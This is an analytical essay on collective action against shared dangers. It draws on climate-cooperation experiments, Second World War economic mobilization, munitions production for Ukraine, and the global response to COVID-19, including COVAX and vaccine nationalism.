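Milinski's players could not discuss their plans. *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change* (Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues, 2011) reports a game in which some groups could announce their intentions twice, and wealth was equal in some groups and unequal in others. The 240 students faced a 50 per cent chance of loss, and a computer made everyone's choices for the first three rounds. In equal groups, it took €2 a round from each player. In unequal groups, it took €4 a round from three players and nothing from the other three, so the "poor" began making their own choices with €28 and the "rich" with €40.

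Without pledges, 5 of 10 equal groups and 2 of 10 unequal groups reached the target. With pledges, 7 of 10 equal groups and 6 of 10 unequal groups did. The samples are small, and even if inequality made no difference, chance would produce a gap as large as 5 to 2 about one time in six. The evidence that pledges help is somewhat stronger. Overall, 13 of 20 groups succeeded with pledges and 7 of 20 without, a gap that chance would produce about one time in eighteen.

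In the unequal groups that succeeded, rich players gave an average of €3.17 in the first round they controlled, compared with €2.06 in those that failed. Rich and poor players in the successful groups each paid about €20 in total. Early generosity may have reassured the poor, but Tavoni and colleagues did not assign it at random, so some groups may have contained more cooperative people. Of the poor players, 90 per cent agreed that the rich should contribute more, but only 62 per cent of the rich did.

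Communication mainly helps people who already want to cooperate. A later experiment, *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, found that it helped cooperative players keep investing after their group had fallen behind, but committed free riders ignored it. A group that contains free riders may therefore need a rule that binds them.

*Cooperating with the future* (Hauser, Rand and colleagues, 2014) studied such a rule in a harder setting, where the people who caused a disaster did not suffer from it. Five players share a pool of 100 units, and each may take up to 20. If they take 50 or fewer in total, the pool refills for the next group of five. If they take more, later groups get nothing. After each group there is an 80 per cent chance that another will follow.

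When players decided individually, 68 per cent took no more than their fair share of 10 units, but they were too few to save most of the pools. Only 4 of the 18 pools that should have passed to a second group survived, and no fourth group received a full pool. When everyone voted and each player took the median amount, all 20 pools survived until the game ended.

If each player is fair with probability 0.68 and greedy players take 20 units, the chance that all five are fair is 0.68⁵, or about 15 per cent. A median vote needs only three fair players out of five, which has a chance of about 81 per cent. The rule would therefore have saved most pools even if nobody had changed their behaviour. But under the rule, 88 per cent of players voted for a fair share, which raises the chance to about 99 per cent. Hauser and colleagues suggest that some people had taken too much only because they expected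 others to, and that a binding vote removed this worry.

The vote had to bind everyone to work well. When it bound only three players and left the other two free to take what they liked, 1.5 per cent of pools survived 15 generations in simulations based on the players' decisions, compared with 84 per cent when it bound all five. Peer punishment is a weaker substitute. Lohse and Waichman (2020), in *The effects of contemporaneous peer punishment on cooperation with the future*, let players in a similar game punish others in their own generation, but this only partly succeeded in sustaining cooperation.

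### How far the games carry over

Most of these players were students or other members of a university community, playing for the price of a few meals. Hauser's players were online workers hired through Amazon Mechanical Turk, according to the economics website Evonomics, so students are not the only people who respond to rules in this way. The effect of small stakes is harder to assess. Multiplying every sum by a thousand would leave the calculations above unchanged, but people might become more careful or more reluctant to part with their money. In the Max Planck Society's *A winning formula for climate change conferences?*, Milinski accepts that real climate negotiations are more complex but maintains that the game represents the basic interaction correctly.

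A larger limitation is that the experimenters supply most of the conditions for latent control. They announce the danger, hand out the money, set the timetable and provide a way to decide. Nobody in the games profits from denying that the threshold exists, and players answer only for themselves, whereas a minister answers to voters and industries. Tavoni and colleagues add that real climate damage arrives gradually and harms some countries more than others. The games are therefore good evidence about one of the five conditions, expecting others to act, but weak evidence about whether a society would meet the other four.

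### What people believe about one another

In a global survey discussed in Carbon Brief's *Why global support for climate action is systematically underestimated*, Andre and colleagues (2024) asked nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries whether they would give 1 per cent of their household income every month to fight global warming. Sixty-nine per cent said yes, and another 6 per cent would give a smaller amount. But in every country, respondents on average underestimated how many of their fellow citizens would give 1 per cent. The average guess across the survey was 43 per cent.

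Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance, and the answers suggest that it makes people less willing to contribute. A person whose guess was one percentage point higher was 0.46 points more likely to be willing to contribute. If the guesses caused the willingness, correcting the 26-point error would add about 12 points to the 69 per cent. But some of the influence probably runs the other way, because people who would give may assume that others are like them. Making the true figure common knowledge would then raise willingness by less.

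Part of the gap may arise because people who don't know a percentage tend to guess near 50, which would produce an underestimate when the true figure is well above that. This can't explain the whole gap, because the average guess was below 50. Respondents may also have been predicting who would actually pay, in which case 43 per cent could be closer to the truth than 69.

People can tell an interviewer they would give money without having to give any. Their answers are still some indication of what they would do. Americans who said they would give 1 per cent also gave 43 per cent more to a climate charity when researchers offered them real money to donate. But a single donation is much easier than a monthly payment, and some people who agree in principle may refuse even small requests. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, a study in 63 countries, found average support of 72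 per cent for climate policies, but only 57 per cent for sharing climate information on social media. Support for sharing ranged from 18 per cent in Latvia to 93 per cent in Kenya.

The 69 per cent also overstates the money available, because willingness was lower in richer countries, where 1 per cent of income is worth far more. It averaged 62 per cent in the richest fifth of countries and 78 per cent in the poorest fifth. Of all respondents, 89 per cent wanted their government to do more, but the question named no tax or regulation, so people who would disagree about specific measures could all say yes.

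## What did mobilization for the Second World War show?

The global climate survey asked people about giving up 1 per cent of their income. During the Second World War, several governments redirected at least half of national income to a single purpose and kept enough records for historians to work out how.

### How far economies shifted

In *The economics of World War II*, the economic historian Mark Harrison (1998) compared the main powers' military spending as a percentage of national income.

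| | 1939 | 1940 | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 2 | 11 | 32 | 43 | 45 |
| Britain | 15 | 44 | 53 | 52 | 55 | 53 |
| Soviet Union | – | 17 | 28 | 61 | 61 | 53 |
| Germany | 23 | 40 | 52 | 63 | 70 | – |

The Soviet Union moved 44 per cent of its national product from civilian to military uses between 1940 and 1942. Britain moved 38 per cent in its fastest two years, the United States about 32 per cent, and Germany 29 per cent. Britain's figure uses each year's prices. The others use constant prices, which remove the effect of weapons becoming cheaper or more expensive relative to other goods.

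Reported spending counts some weapons twice, because a tank that America built and gave to Britain appears in both countries' accounts. Harrison (1988), in *Resource mobilization for World War II*, therefore separated what each country's war effort used from what its own economy supplied. At the peak, Britain's war effort used 57 per cent of its national income, while its economy supplied 47 per cent. America's war effort used 47 per cent, while its economy supplied 54 per cent, including what it sent to allies. The Soviet figures are less certain. This earlier article puts Soviet spending in 1942 at 75 per cent, partly because it defines income more narrowly.

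Workers moved as well as money. Harrison gives these shares of the working population:

| | War industry, 1939 or 1940 | War industry, 1943 | Armed forces, 1939 or 1940 | Armed forces, 1943 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 8% | 19% | 1% | 16% |
| Britain | 16% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Soviet Union | 8% | 31% | 6% | 23% |
| Germany | 14% | 14% | 4% | 23% |

"War industry" here covers armaments, shipbuilding, engineering, metalworking and chemicals. A German factory that switched from tractors to tanks counted as war industry both before and after the switch, which is one reason Germany's share hardly moved. Germany also had 7.5 million prisoners of war and forced labourers from abroad by 1944. That year the Soviet Union had 12.2 million people in uniform, the United States 11.4 million, Germany 9.4 million and Britain 5 million.

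Aircraft are easier to compare than money. Harrison gives the output of combat aircraft in thousands:

| | 1940 | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | – | 1.4 (one month) | 24.9 | 54.1 | 74.1 |
| Britain | 8.6 | 13.2 | 17.7 | 21.2 | 22.7 |
| Soviet Union | – | 8.2 (six months) | 21.7 | 29.9 | 33.2 |
| Germany | 6.6 | 8.4 | 11.6 | 19.3 | 34.1 |

The American figure for 1941 covers only December, when the country entered the war. At that rate its factories would have built about 17,000 aircraft in a year, so output rose more than fourfold by 1944, not fiftyfold as readers might infer from the table.

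In May 1940, when the Army's air corps had only 2,665 planes, President Franklin Roosevelt called for the capacity to build 50,000 military aircraft a year. Three years later, American factories exceeded that rate with combat aircraft alone. This is a clear case of exercised control because Roosevelt had stated the goal in advance.

### How the United States redirected its economy

Roosevelt's administration did not set out to run a planned economy. Bossie and Mason (2020) explain in *The Public Role in Economic Transformation* that officials expected the profits on military orders to persuade private firms to build the factories. Most firms were reluctant because the military had abruptly cancelled its contracts after the First World War, and nobody knew how long the new war would last or whether anyone would want a bomber factory afterwards.

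The government first tried to make investment more attractive. It let firms write off a defence plant against tax at 20 per cent a year, instead of the usual 5 per cent for buildings and 10 per cent for equipment. Firms used this mainly for safe projects they would probably have built anyway. Another scheme promised to repay the cost of a plant in sixty monthly instalments. The payments started only when the plant was finished, so the firm had to borrow the money first, and banks thought the loans too risky.

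In August 1940 a federal lending agency set up the Defense Plant Corporation, which built and owned factories. This worked better than having manufacturers borrow to build their own, as the early case of Wright Aeronautical shows. Wright had an order for 12,000 aircraft engines but lacked the capacity to make them. If it borrowed to build a plant and the orders stopped, it would be in serious financial trouble. If the orders continued, the government's payments for engines would cover the loan, and Wright would own a factory that taxpayers had bought. The Defense Plant Corporation instead kept ownership of the plant and leased it to Wright for one dollar a year.

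The corporation paid for roughly a third of the plant and equipment built during the war. The federal government as a whole invested about $20 billion in war industries, more than two-thirds of the total, according to figures Bossie and Mason take from the historian Mark Wilson. The government paid the full cost of 22 of the 25 largest plants.

Small firms needed a different kind of assurance. Makers of lathes and drills would not expand without orders, but aircraft makers ordered machine tools only after winning contracts of their own. The Defense Plant Corporation solved this by advancing 30 per cent of a tool's price and promising to pay the other 70 per cent if no buyer appeared. It ordered nearly $2 billion worth of tools on these terms. Buyers took almost all of them, and only $23 million worth went into storage. The promise cost little because it changed what the toolmakers expected,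 just as a binding vote reassured players in the laboratory games.

By early 1942 Japan had captured the source of 97 per cent of America's rubber supply, so the United States had to build a new synthetic rubber industry. The corporation spent $700 million on 51 plants, and output rose more than thirtyfold between 1941 and 1945.

However, the government could not increase the supply of metal just by spending more. Harrison reports that by mid-1942 it had signed war contracts worth more than the national product of 1941, and its agencies were competing for the same resources. Officials had been giving urgent orders a priority rating, but they gave out so many high ratings that a rating no longer guaranteed delivery. Under the Controlled Materials Plan, which took full effect in 1943, the War Production Board estimated the supply of steel, copper and aluminium and divided it among the armed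 services and other large users. These users then divided their shares among their contractors, so total claims could no longer exceed the metal available.

The government also stopped firms from making some goods. Civilian car production ended in February 1942, which freed factories, metal and skilled workers for military use. *Public Spending as an Engine of Growth and Equality*, a companion paper by Mason and Bossie (2020), reports that purchases of durable goods fell by half between 1941 and 1945. Families kept their old cars running and took more trains, buses and taxis.

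This left households with more money than they could spend. In 1944 total civilian pay was 170 per cent higher than in 1940, but civilian consumption was only about 5 per cent higher. If people had tried to spend the same share of their pay as before, prices would have had to rise to more than two and a half times their old level. The government used several measures to prevent this:

- Taxes took part of the money. From 1943 employers deducted income tax from wages before workers received them.
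- War bonds persuaded households to lend money to the government that they would otherwise have tried to spend.
- In May 1942 the price office froze most prices at their level in March, and it tightened the controls in 1943. By the official index, inflation fell from almost 11 per cent in 1942 to 1.6 per cent in 1944. Other estimates suggest that it fell only by about half.
- Rationing shared out goods that were scarce at the controlled price. Petrol was plentiful, but officials rationed it to make people drive less and so save the rubber in their tyres.

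Many business leaders fought the expansion of government. J. Howard Pew of Sun Oil argued that if war production depended on government control, "Hitlerism wins" even if Hitler lost. Mobilization went ahead despite this disagreement because firms earned a secure profit from running the new plants while the government carried the risk.

### The years between warning and effort

Once governments committed themselves, most of the shift took two or three years. They often took longer than that to commit.

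Britain began to rearm in 1935, after its planners had stopped assuming that no major war would come within ten years and had named Germany and Japan as possible aggressors. But the government held until March 1938 that rearmament should not interfere with normal trade, and planned for only a limited war until Germany occupied Prague in March 1939. Military spending was 7 per cent of national income in 1938 and passed 50 per cent in 1941, six years after rearmament began.

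The United States had a clear warning when France fell in June 1940, but its military spending did not level off until 1943. Harrison finds that its war agencies took eighteen months to settle into a coherent system. No office oversaw the whole effort until May 1943.

The Soviet Union mobilized fastest, but it had prepared for years. Civilian factories already made parts for weapons and were ready to convert. When Germany invaded in June 1941, managers and workers began converting plants and moving them east, often without waiting for permission from Moscow. They resemble Lovett and Pettit's capable teams because they already knew what to do. Weapons output had multiplied by the end of the year, but improvisation had contributed to shortages of steel, coal, electricity and food that threatened to halt production. Soviet leaders needed about eighteen months to build a coordinated system.

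Geography gave Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union time to make mistakes. The Channel protected Britain, two oceans protected the United States, and the Soviet Union could lose much of its territory and keep fighting. France had about five million soldiers under arms in 1939 but was defeated the next year. Harrison argues that Germany's opponents could have deterred it, or denied it victory at little loss to themselves, only by rearming in peacetime far more than Germany did. By the time the danger was obvious to voters and ministers, it was too late for either.

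Danger did not guarantee mobilization either. Italy's military spending never rose above 23 per cent of national income, even in the year the Allies invaded. Japan's reached 76 per cent in 1944, but its economy then collapsed. Harrison thinks the decisive ability was keeping an economy working as a whole under extreme stress. He rejects historians' earlier explanations, which were how close a country was to the fighting and how centrally it planned, because Italy faced invasion and Japan planned heavily. Both countries depended on imported fuel and materials that the Allies could cut off. China's economy was larger than that of Japan and its colonies, but it was much poorer and disintegrated under attack. Britain also relied on imports, but it had the transport, trade and administration to bring in food and ration it. Much of a country's latent control therefore lay in ordinary civilian institutions.

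### A contest between nations

Much of each side's mobilization went into offsetting the other's. Between 1942 and 1944 the great powers built more than 400,000 combat aircraft, and the Allies built 2.6 for every Axis one. The ratio would have been the same if both sides had built half as many, so for humanity as a whole this production was a failure.

The competition Murphy describes also gave each government a strong reason to mobilize. A shared danger such as a virus threatens everyone, but the country that works hardest against it does not gain victory over the one that does least.

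Even so, the war provides some evidence of control above the national level. The Allied governments distrusted one another but pooled resources. The United States supplied its allies with weapons, vehicles and food under the Lend-Lease programme, and net imports were worth 17 or 18 per cent of Soviet national income in 1943 and 1944. From June 1941 to January 1944, the Soviet Union faced at least 90 per cent of Germany's frontline ground forces. Germany, Italy and Japan each fought largely on their own resources. The Allies could divide the work because each gained directly from the others' success against a common enemy. Their partnership broke down soon after that enemy surrendered, so it is weak evidence that rivals will cooperate against a danger other than a shared military enemy.

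### Idle workers

The United States entered the war after a decade of depression, with workers and factories idle. Its output grew by nearly 80 per cent between 1939 and 1944. In a rough breakdown that Mason and Bossie take from the historian Hugh Rockoff, extra workers account for 20 points of this growth, longer hours for 20, moves into more productive industries for 10, new capital for 10, and greater efficiency for 20. A country already at full employment could not repeat the gain from extra workers, and it would soon run into limits on hours.

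Unemployment explains less of the mobilization than it seems to. The armed forces, war factories and civilian government took on about 13 million more people. Only about 5 million of them had been unemployed, while some 8 million, many of them women, had not been in the labour force. Some of the unemployed would also have found work in peacetime. The economic historian Alexander Field, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Was World War II good for the American economy?* (2011), points out that housebuilding was already growing strongly from 1939 to 1941, and he expects that employment would have kept growing without the war. If so, some of the people who joined the war effort would otherwise have been building houses.

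The Soviet Union provides a better test because it had no idle workers. By Harrison's corrected figures, its output fell by about a third between 1940 and 1942, while military spending rose from 17 to 61 per cent of output. Output for all other purposes therefore fell by more than two-thirds, though part of the fall reflects the loss of land and people to German occupation. The same calculation for the United States from 1940 to 1944 gives a fall of about a tenth. Spare capacity largely determined how much civilians had to give up, but a country could redirect its economy without any. The Soviet government did so partly through coercion, and it is doubtful whether a democracy could have imposed so large a loss.

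Idle workers were also a form of latent capacity. They were available throughout the 1930s, when the United States had urgent work for them at home. An essay in The American Prospect attributes the failure to mobilize them before the war partly to ideology, because even Roosevelt could not then intervene on the necessary scale. On this account, Americans had the resources to end the Depression years earlier but lacked a way to decide to use them.

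### Disputes over the figures

The economist Robert Higgs (1992) argues in *Wartime Prosperity?* that the usual picture of wartime prosperity is false, because national income statistics mislead in a command economy. These statistics value goods at their prices, and prices are a poor measure of what people value when the government decides what to buy and fixes what others may charge. Hidden inflation distorts the statistics further. Suppose households spend 50 per cent more on goods, and official prices have risen by 25 per cent. Real consumption then appears to have grown by 20 per cent. If worse quality and black markets mean that true prices rose by 50 per cent, it hasn't grown at all. Higgs concludes that consumers' well-being deteriorated during the war.

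Mason and Bossie answer with physical quantities. Americans ate 142 pounds of meat each in 1940 and 154 in 1944. Even with rationing, civilians bought about 5 per cent more shoes a year from 1942 to 1944 than they had in 1941. Butter consumption did fall. Mason and Bossie concede that consumers bought less during the war, especially in 1943, than in the boom just before America entered it, but they think the 1930s are the fairer comparison.

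Much of this dispute is about the baseline, and it matters less for latent control than for claims about prosperity, because aircraft can be counted without a price index. If Higgs is right about living standards, Americans gave up more to redirect their economy than the statistics indicate. That would make their willingness to do it more impressive, but it would also weaken the hope that a modern emergency programme could be almost painless.

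The evidence is mixed on whether mobilization made industry more efficient. Mason and Bossie report that aircraft makers needed 3.2 hours of work for each pound of airframe in 1942 and 0.47 hours by 1945, nearly a sevenfold improvement. They also cite Rockoff's estimate that total factor productivity, the output obtained from a given amount of labour and capital, rose by nearly 3.5 per cent a year. Field (2023), in *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948*, finds that total factor productivity in manufacturing fell by 1.4 per cent a year, which would leave it about 9 per cent lower after seven years.

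The two estimates cover different years and different parts of the economy. Workers who build thousands of identical weapons get much better at it, but factories lose output when they first switch to unfamiliar products, and the workers' experience is of limited use once the orders stop. Field's result is a serious objection to the claim that the war made American industry more productive in the long run, but a much weaker objection to the claim that a government can quickly obtain enormous quantities of a particular product.

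The value of public investment is also in dispute. Higgs (2004), in *Wartime Socialization of Investment*, notes that net government investment from 1942 to 1945 was $99.4 billion, while net private investment was slightly negative. He argues that most of this government investment had little or no value beyond winning the war. Bossie and Mason reply that government-built plants produced about half of America's aluminium in 1947 and made up about a quarter of private manufacturing capital in the late 1940s. Both could be right, since official statistics count warships and bombers as investment. Bossie and Mason's figure for war industries, $20 billion, is about a fifth of Higgs's total, so the factories could have been useful for decades even if most of the rest was soon scrapped.

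### Could it happen again?

Western efforts to supply Ukraine with artillery shells after Russia's invasion in February 2022 are a recent test of this capacity. In March 2023 the European Union's governments promised Ukraine a million rounds within a year, but they had delivered only about half by the deadline. The European Commission then aimed for the capacity to make two million a year by the end of 2025. The United States made about 14,000 standard 155-millimetre shells a month before the invasion and aimed for 100,000 a month by October 2025. In mid-2025 it was making about 40,000 a month, and officials had moved the target date into 2026.

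American shell output had roughly tripled in three years. The economist Raymond Goldsmith, whose estimates Harrison reproduces, put American munitions production in 1943 at about 25 times its 1940 level. The comparison is unfair in one respect, because no Western government tried to repeat the wartime effort. None closed its car industry or rationed metal, and American military spending stayed at around 3 per cent of national income. The shell figures show how much control these governments exercised, which may be far less than they could exercise if their own survival were at stake.

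Some of the old obstacles remain. Manufacturers were again reluctant to expand until governments offered long contracts, because they feared that demand would disappear when the fighting stopped. The United States has also lost some capacity. It stopped making the explosive TNT in 1986, and the Army did not sign a contract for a new plant until November 2024. The plant will take years to build. Factories employed about a third of American workers outside farming in 1940 and employ about 8 per cent today. The country is far richer than it was in 1940 and could pay for a much larger effort, but it has fewer assembly lines to convert and would have to build more of its war industry from scratch.

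## What did the response to COVID-19 show?

Early in 2020 nearly every government faced the same danger at almost the same time, so the pandemic is a better test than a war of whether humanity can act on its own behalf. Governments were much better at responding in parallel, with each protecting its own population, than at responding jointly by pooling information, supplies and money.

### How fast restrictions spread

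A team at Oxford University, helped by more than four hundred volunteers, recorded what governments did each day in over 180 countries. Its stringency index runs from 0 to 100 and rises as a government closes schools and workplaces, bans gatherings and restricts movement. Phillips, Zhang and Petherick report in *A year of living distantly* (2021) that 90 per cent of countries scored between 0 and 25 at the start of March 2020. By the end of the month, 90 per cent scored between 45 and 95, although most had not yet recorded a death from the virus.

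Most governments made this jump within the same two weeks. In *A Global Panel Database of Pandemic Policies (Oxford COVID-19 Government Response Tracker)*, Hale, Angrist and colleagues point out that governments would have moved at different times if each had been responding to its own outbreak. They suggest that countries may have watched their neighbours and reacted together.

Sebhatu, Wennberg and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining the homogeneous diffusion of COVID-19 nonpharmaceutical interventions across heterogeneous countries*, tested this idea on the members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Four of the five measures they plotted spread to about 80 per cent of these countries within two weeks in March. Governments tended to adopt a measure sooner if more of their neighbours already had. The more democratic countries moved later, but their neighbours' decisions influenced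 them more. Sebhatu and colleagues reason that a minister who is unsure whether a policy works is safer doing what others do, because nobody can then accuse the country of lagging behind.

Neighbouring countries also share travellers and news, so some of the apparent copying may have been a common reaction to the same events. Governments had seen hospitals overwhelmed in northern Italy, and the World Health Organization (WHO) called the outbreak a pandemic on 11 March. Still, copying would explain how so many countries moved together without a treaty. Every closure was public, so ministers and voters could see that other countries were already making the sacrifice, which satisfied one of the five conditions for latent control.

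Copying led to poor timing. Phillips and colleagues count 72 countries that still had not recorded an outbreak above 50 cases a day by June 2020 and had begun to relax their precautions. Some of them had used up money and patience before the virus spread widely there. Few governments held out against the trend for long. Sweden, which became famous for holding out, scored 22 on 16 March, when Denmark, Finland and Norway scored between 57 and 66. *The COVID-19 pandemic and the timing of government response*, a comparison of the four countries, puts Sweden at 54 two weeks later.

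The first wave of restrictions probably did much to slow the spread of the virus. Recorded new cases worldwide grew about 2.4-fold each week, from 5,700 a week in late February to 479,000 a week at the start of April. They then stayed between 500,000 and 600,000 a week for five weeks. Wider testing accounts for part of the rise, and people would have avoided one another to some extent without any orders, so the restrictions were not the only cause of the plateau.

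Governments' responses soon diverged, and most became slower to act. The Philippines imposed its first stay-at-home order at 19 recorded cases a day, its second at about 560 and its third at about 2,500. Phillips and colleagues find the same pattern in most countries that locked down repeatedly. The pattern may exaggerate how much more tolerant governments became, since better testing finds more of the cases that exist. Australia acted at lower case counts each time, imposing successive orders at about 330, 60, 19 and 5 cases a day, and some of its later orders lasted less than a week. Australia, Vietnam and New Zealand were carrying out 500 to 1,000 tests for each case they found, compared with five to ten in Colombia and Indonesia. They could act early because this testing detected outbreaks while they were still small.

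### Money and vaccines

Governments also spent on a scale without precedent in peacetime. Lizarazo, Piazza and colleagues (2021), at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), put the fiscal measures that governments had announced by the autumn of 2021 at $16.9 trillion. The sum includes measures planned for later years, and a large part of it was never ordinary spending. Of an earlier total of $16 trillion, Lawder (2021) reported, $6 trillion consisted of loans, guarantees and injections of capital into businesses. Budget deficits give a better idea of what governments spent beyond their income:

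| | Deficit in 2019 (% of GDP) | Deficit in 2020 (% of GDP) |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced economies | 3.0 | 10.8 |
| Emerging economies | 4.7 | 9.6 |
| Low-income developing countries | 3.9 | 5.2 |

Deficits in advanced economies widened by nearly 8 per cent of GDP in one year, partly because tax receipts fell. This was a large increase, but America's military spending rose by over 40 per cent of national income in the Second World War. Wartime governments also spent for a different purpose, which was to move people into new work. In 2020 governments mostly paid people and firms to get through a period of reduced activity, while nurses, drivers and shop workers kept working.

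Low-income countries could not do the same because few lenders would finance them, whereas central banks in rich countries bought huge amounts of government debt. According to the IMF, advanced economies and China accounted for more than 90 per cent of the new public and private debt the world took on in 2020. A poor country's government may have noticed the danger and had full authority to act, but lacked the resources to let people stay at home.

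Vaccine development was the greatest success. Scientists published the virus's genetic sequence on 11 January 2020. Governments and charities had founded the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) three years earlier to fund vaccines against epidemic diseases. It had begun its first three COVID-19 vaccine programmes by 23 January, according to *A leap forward in vaccine technology* by Gavi, an alliance that buys vaccines for poorer countries. Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine on 2 December, 326 days after the sequence appeared. The mumps vaccine of the 1960s, often cited as the previous record, had taken about four years. The COVID-19 vaccines that CEPI (2022) examined took between 326 and 706 days.

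Scientists had a head start because they had spent years studying related coronaviruses and new ways of making vaccines. Firms then overlapped stages of testing that they would normally run in sequence, and began production before they knew the results. Governments made this possible by taking on the financial risk, as they had with wartime factories. In July 2020, for example, the United States promised Pfizer $1.95 billion for 100 million doses if regulators authorised its vaccine.

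Even this record took 326 days, during which 70 million cases and 1.6 million deaths were recorded, according to Gavi's *Could we get a pandemic vaccine in 100 days?* Both figures are probably undercounts. CEPI now aims to have a vaccine ready within 100 days of recognising a new threat. CEPI's *100 days to save eight million lives* publicises a modelling study of what that speed would have achieved against COVID-19. CEPI raises money for the goal, but CEPI also warned in its 2022 report that the goal is worth pursuing only with safeguards against the risks of moving so fast.

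### The weeks after the alarm

Joint action against COVID-19 began badly. In *COVID-19: Make it the Last Pandemic* (2021), the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, set up at the request of WHO's member states, concluded that institutions had "failed to protect people". WHO declared an international emergency on 30 January 2020, but according to Medical Brief, the panel thought it should have done so on 22 January, when its emergency committee first met. The panel called the month after the declaration "lost" because many countries waited to see what would happen when they could still have contained the virus.

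The lost month probably did more harm than the eight days. If infections multiply by 2.4 each week, as recorded cases did in March, they grow about 2.7-fold in eight days and 33-fold in four weeks. An earlier declaration might also have made little difference to governments that ignored the one they got. The declaration of 30 January was WHO's highest formal alarm under international law at the time, and the word "pandemic" had no legal force. Governments had the information in January, but most acted only after they had heard that word and the visible disaster in the hospitals of Italy, a country like their own, had persuaded them.

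The Lancet Commission on lessons for the future from the COVID-19 pandemic (2022), a group of experts led by the economist Jeffrey Sachs, blamed both WHO and national governments. It criticised WHO for reacting too cautiously and for taking too long to accept that the virus travels through the air. It faulted governments for failing to coordinate their strategies, fund poorer countries and learn from those that were doing better. The commission estimated about 300 deaths per million people in WHO's Western Pacific region, which includes China, Japan and Australia, and about 4,000 per million in Europe and the Americas. It attributed the difference partly to experience of SARS, a related disease that struck East Asia in 2003. Its figures understate the Western Pacific's eventual death toll because they stop before December 2022, when China abandoned its restrictions and the virus spread through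 the country. Even when later deaths are counted, death rates were much lower in countries such as Japan, South Korea and New Zealand, which had vaccinated most people before the virus spread widely.

Meanwhile governments competed for supplies. By late April 2020 the World Trade Organization had counted 80 countries and customs territories with new limits on exports, mostly of masks, gloves, medicines and other medical goods. A country that keeps exporting masks while others stop may run out, so each ban gave other governments a reason to impose their own. Germany and France restricted exports of protective equipment in early March, even to Italy. They eased the restrictions on sales to other European Union members within weeks, after the European Commission objected and introduced a common control on exports to the rest of the world. No global body could press countries to share supplies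 as the Commission had pressed its members.

### What happened to COVAX

COVAX was the main attempt to share vaccines. Gavi, CEPI and WHO set it up in 2020 so that rich and poor countries could buy vaccines together. Members would share the risk of any one vaccine failing, and each would first receive enough to cover the fifth of its population most in need. It aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021.

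Rich countries supported COVAX but also bought vaccines directly from manufacturers, earlier than COVAX did and with more money. COVAX made its first delivery, to Ghana, on 24 February 2021, eleven weeks after Britain had begun vaccinating. It was counting on the Serum Institute of India for much of its early supply. But infections surged in India, and the government held back vaccines for its own people from the spring until late in the year.

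| | COVAX doses |
|---|---|
| Target for the end of 2021 | 2 billion |
| Delivered by early September 2021 | about 240 million |
| Delivered by mid-January 2022 | 1 billion |
| Delivered by the end of 2023, when COVAX closed | nearly 2 billion |

By the end of 2021, about three-quarters of people in high-income countries had received at least one vaccine dose, but fewer than a tenth of people in low-income countries had. WHO had asked every country to vaccinate 40 per cent of its people by then, and 92 of WHO's 194 members missed the target. Medical Xpress (2021) reported in May that the Independent Panel had called on the richest countries to donate a billion doses. Many donations did not arrive until late in the year, and some were close to their expiry dates.

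COVAX still supplied about three-quarters of the doses that low-income countries received. Gavi estimates that COVAX's deliveries to 146 countries saved 2.7 million lives, though it is judging its own programme, and the estimate depends on what those countries would have obtained otherwise. No earlier scheme had supplied new vaccines to so many countries during a pandemic. COVAX failed mainly because its doses arrived late, and a dose saves far fewer lives after most people have caught the virus.

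### How many deaths were avoidable?

Official death counts miss people who died untested, so researchers estimate excess deaths, the number of deaths from all causes above the number expected from earlier years. WHO (2022) estimated 14.9 million excess deaths for 2020 and 2021, with a range of 13.3 to 16.6 million, compared with the 5.4 million COVID-19 deaths that countries had reported. Only about half of the countries had monthly death records for even part of the period, and WHO's statisticians used a model to fill in the others. India's government disputed the estimate for India, which was about ten times the official count. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, a research centre in Seattle, separately estimated 18.2 million excess deaths worldwide.

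Watson and colleagues (2022), in *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination*, estimated that vaccines prevented 14.4 million deaths in the year to 8 December 2021 based on official death counts, or 19.8 million based on excess deaths. They fitted a model of the epidemic to the deaths in 185 countries and territories, then ran it again with no vaccination.

They assumed that, without vaccines, people and governments would have behaved as they did in reality. This is the sleepwalk bias that Schubert describes, because people would surely have become more careful as deaths rose. The estimate is therefore probably too high, although the extra caution would itself have done serious harm. Ioannidis and colleagues (2025) arrived at a far lower estimate of about 2.5 million deaths averted between 2020 and 2024, with a range of 1.4 to 4 million. They multiplied estimates of how many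 people were infected, how deadly infection was and how well vaccines worked, and they took infection to be less deadly than many other researchers do. The two estimates differ by a factor of nearly eight, but by either one vaccines saved millions of people.

Watson and colleagues calculate that about 600,000 more people would have lived if every country had met WHO's 40 per cent vaccination target. In low-income countries, this would have more than doubled the number of deaths that vaccines prevented. Moore and colleagues (2022) estimated that sharing the existing supply of vaccines without regard to national wealth would have prevented 1.3 million deaths by the end of 2021. Both calculations assume that health services could have delivered the doses and that people would have accepted them, which was not true everywhere. Vaccine nationalism probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths,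 and perhaps more than a million, though vaccines saved more lives than that even with unfair distribution.

### Trust and compliance

Before the pandemic, experts scored countries on how well they could handle an outbreak. The United States ranked first on the best-known list, the 2019 Global Health Security Index. *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky et al., 2022) compared such scores with estimated infections in 177 countries up to September 2021 and found no meaningful relationship.

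Trust was a better predictor of how countries fared. Countries where more people trusted their government, and especially one another, had lower infection rates. Among richer countries, those with more trust also vaccinated more of their people. If the relationship were causal, raising trust in other people to at least Denmark's level in every country would have cut infections worldwide by about 40 per cent, and doing the same for trust in government would have cut them by about 13 per cent. The difference is interesting because trust in other people is close to the belief that others will do their part, which mattered so much in the laboratory games.

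The comparison can't establish that trust caused the difference. High-trust countries also tend to have competent officials and generous sick pay, and statistical adjustments only partly remove these influences. Surveys of trust are hard to compare between democracies and countries where it's risky to criticise the government. Most of the variation in infections remained unexplained, and trust had no clear link with the share of infected people who died. The result is a reason to take trust seriously, but the 40 per cent figure is best read as an illustration.

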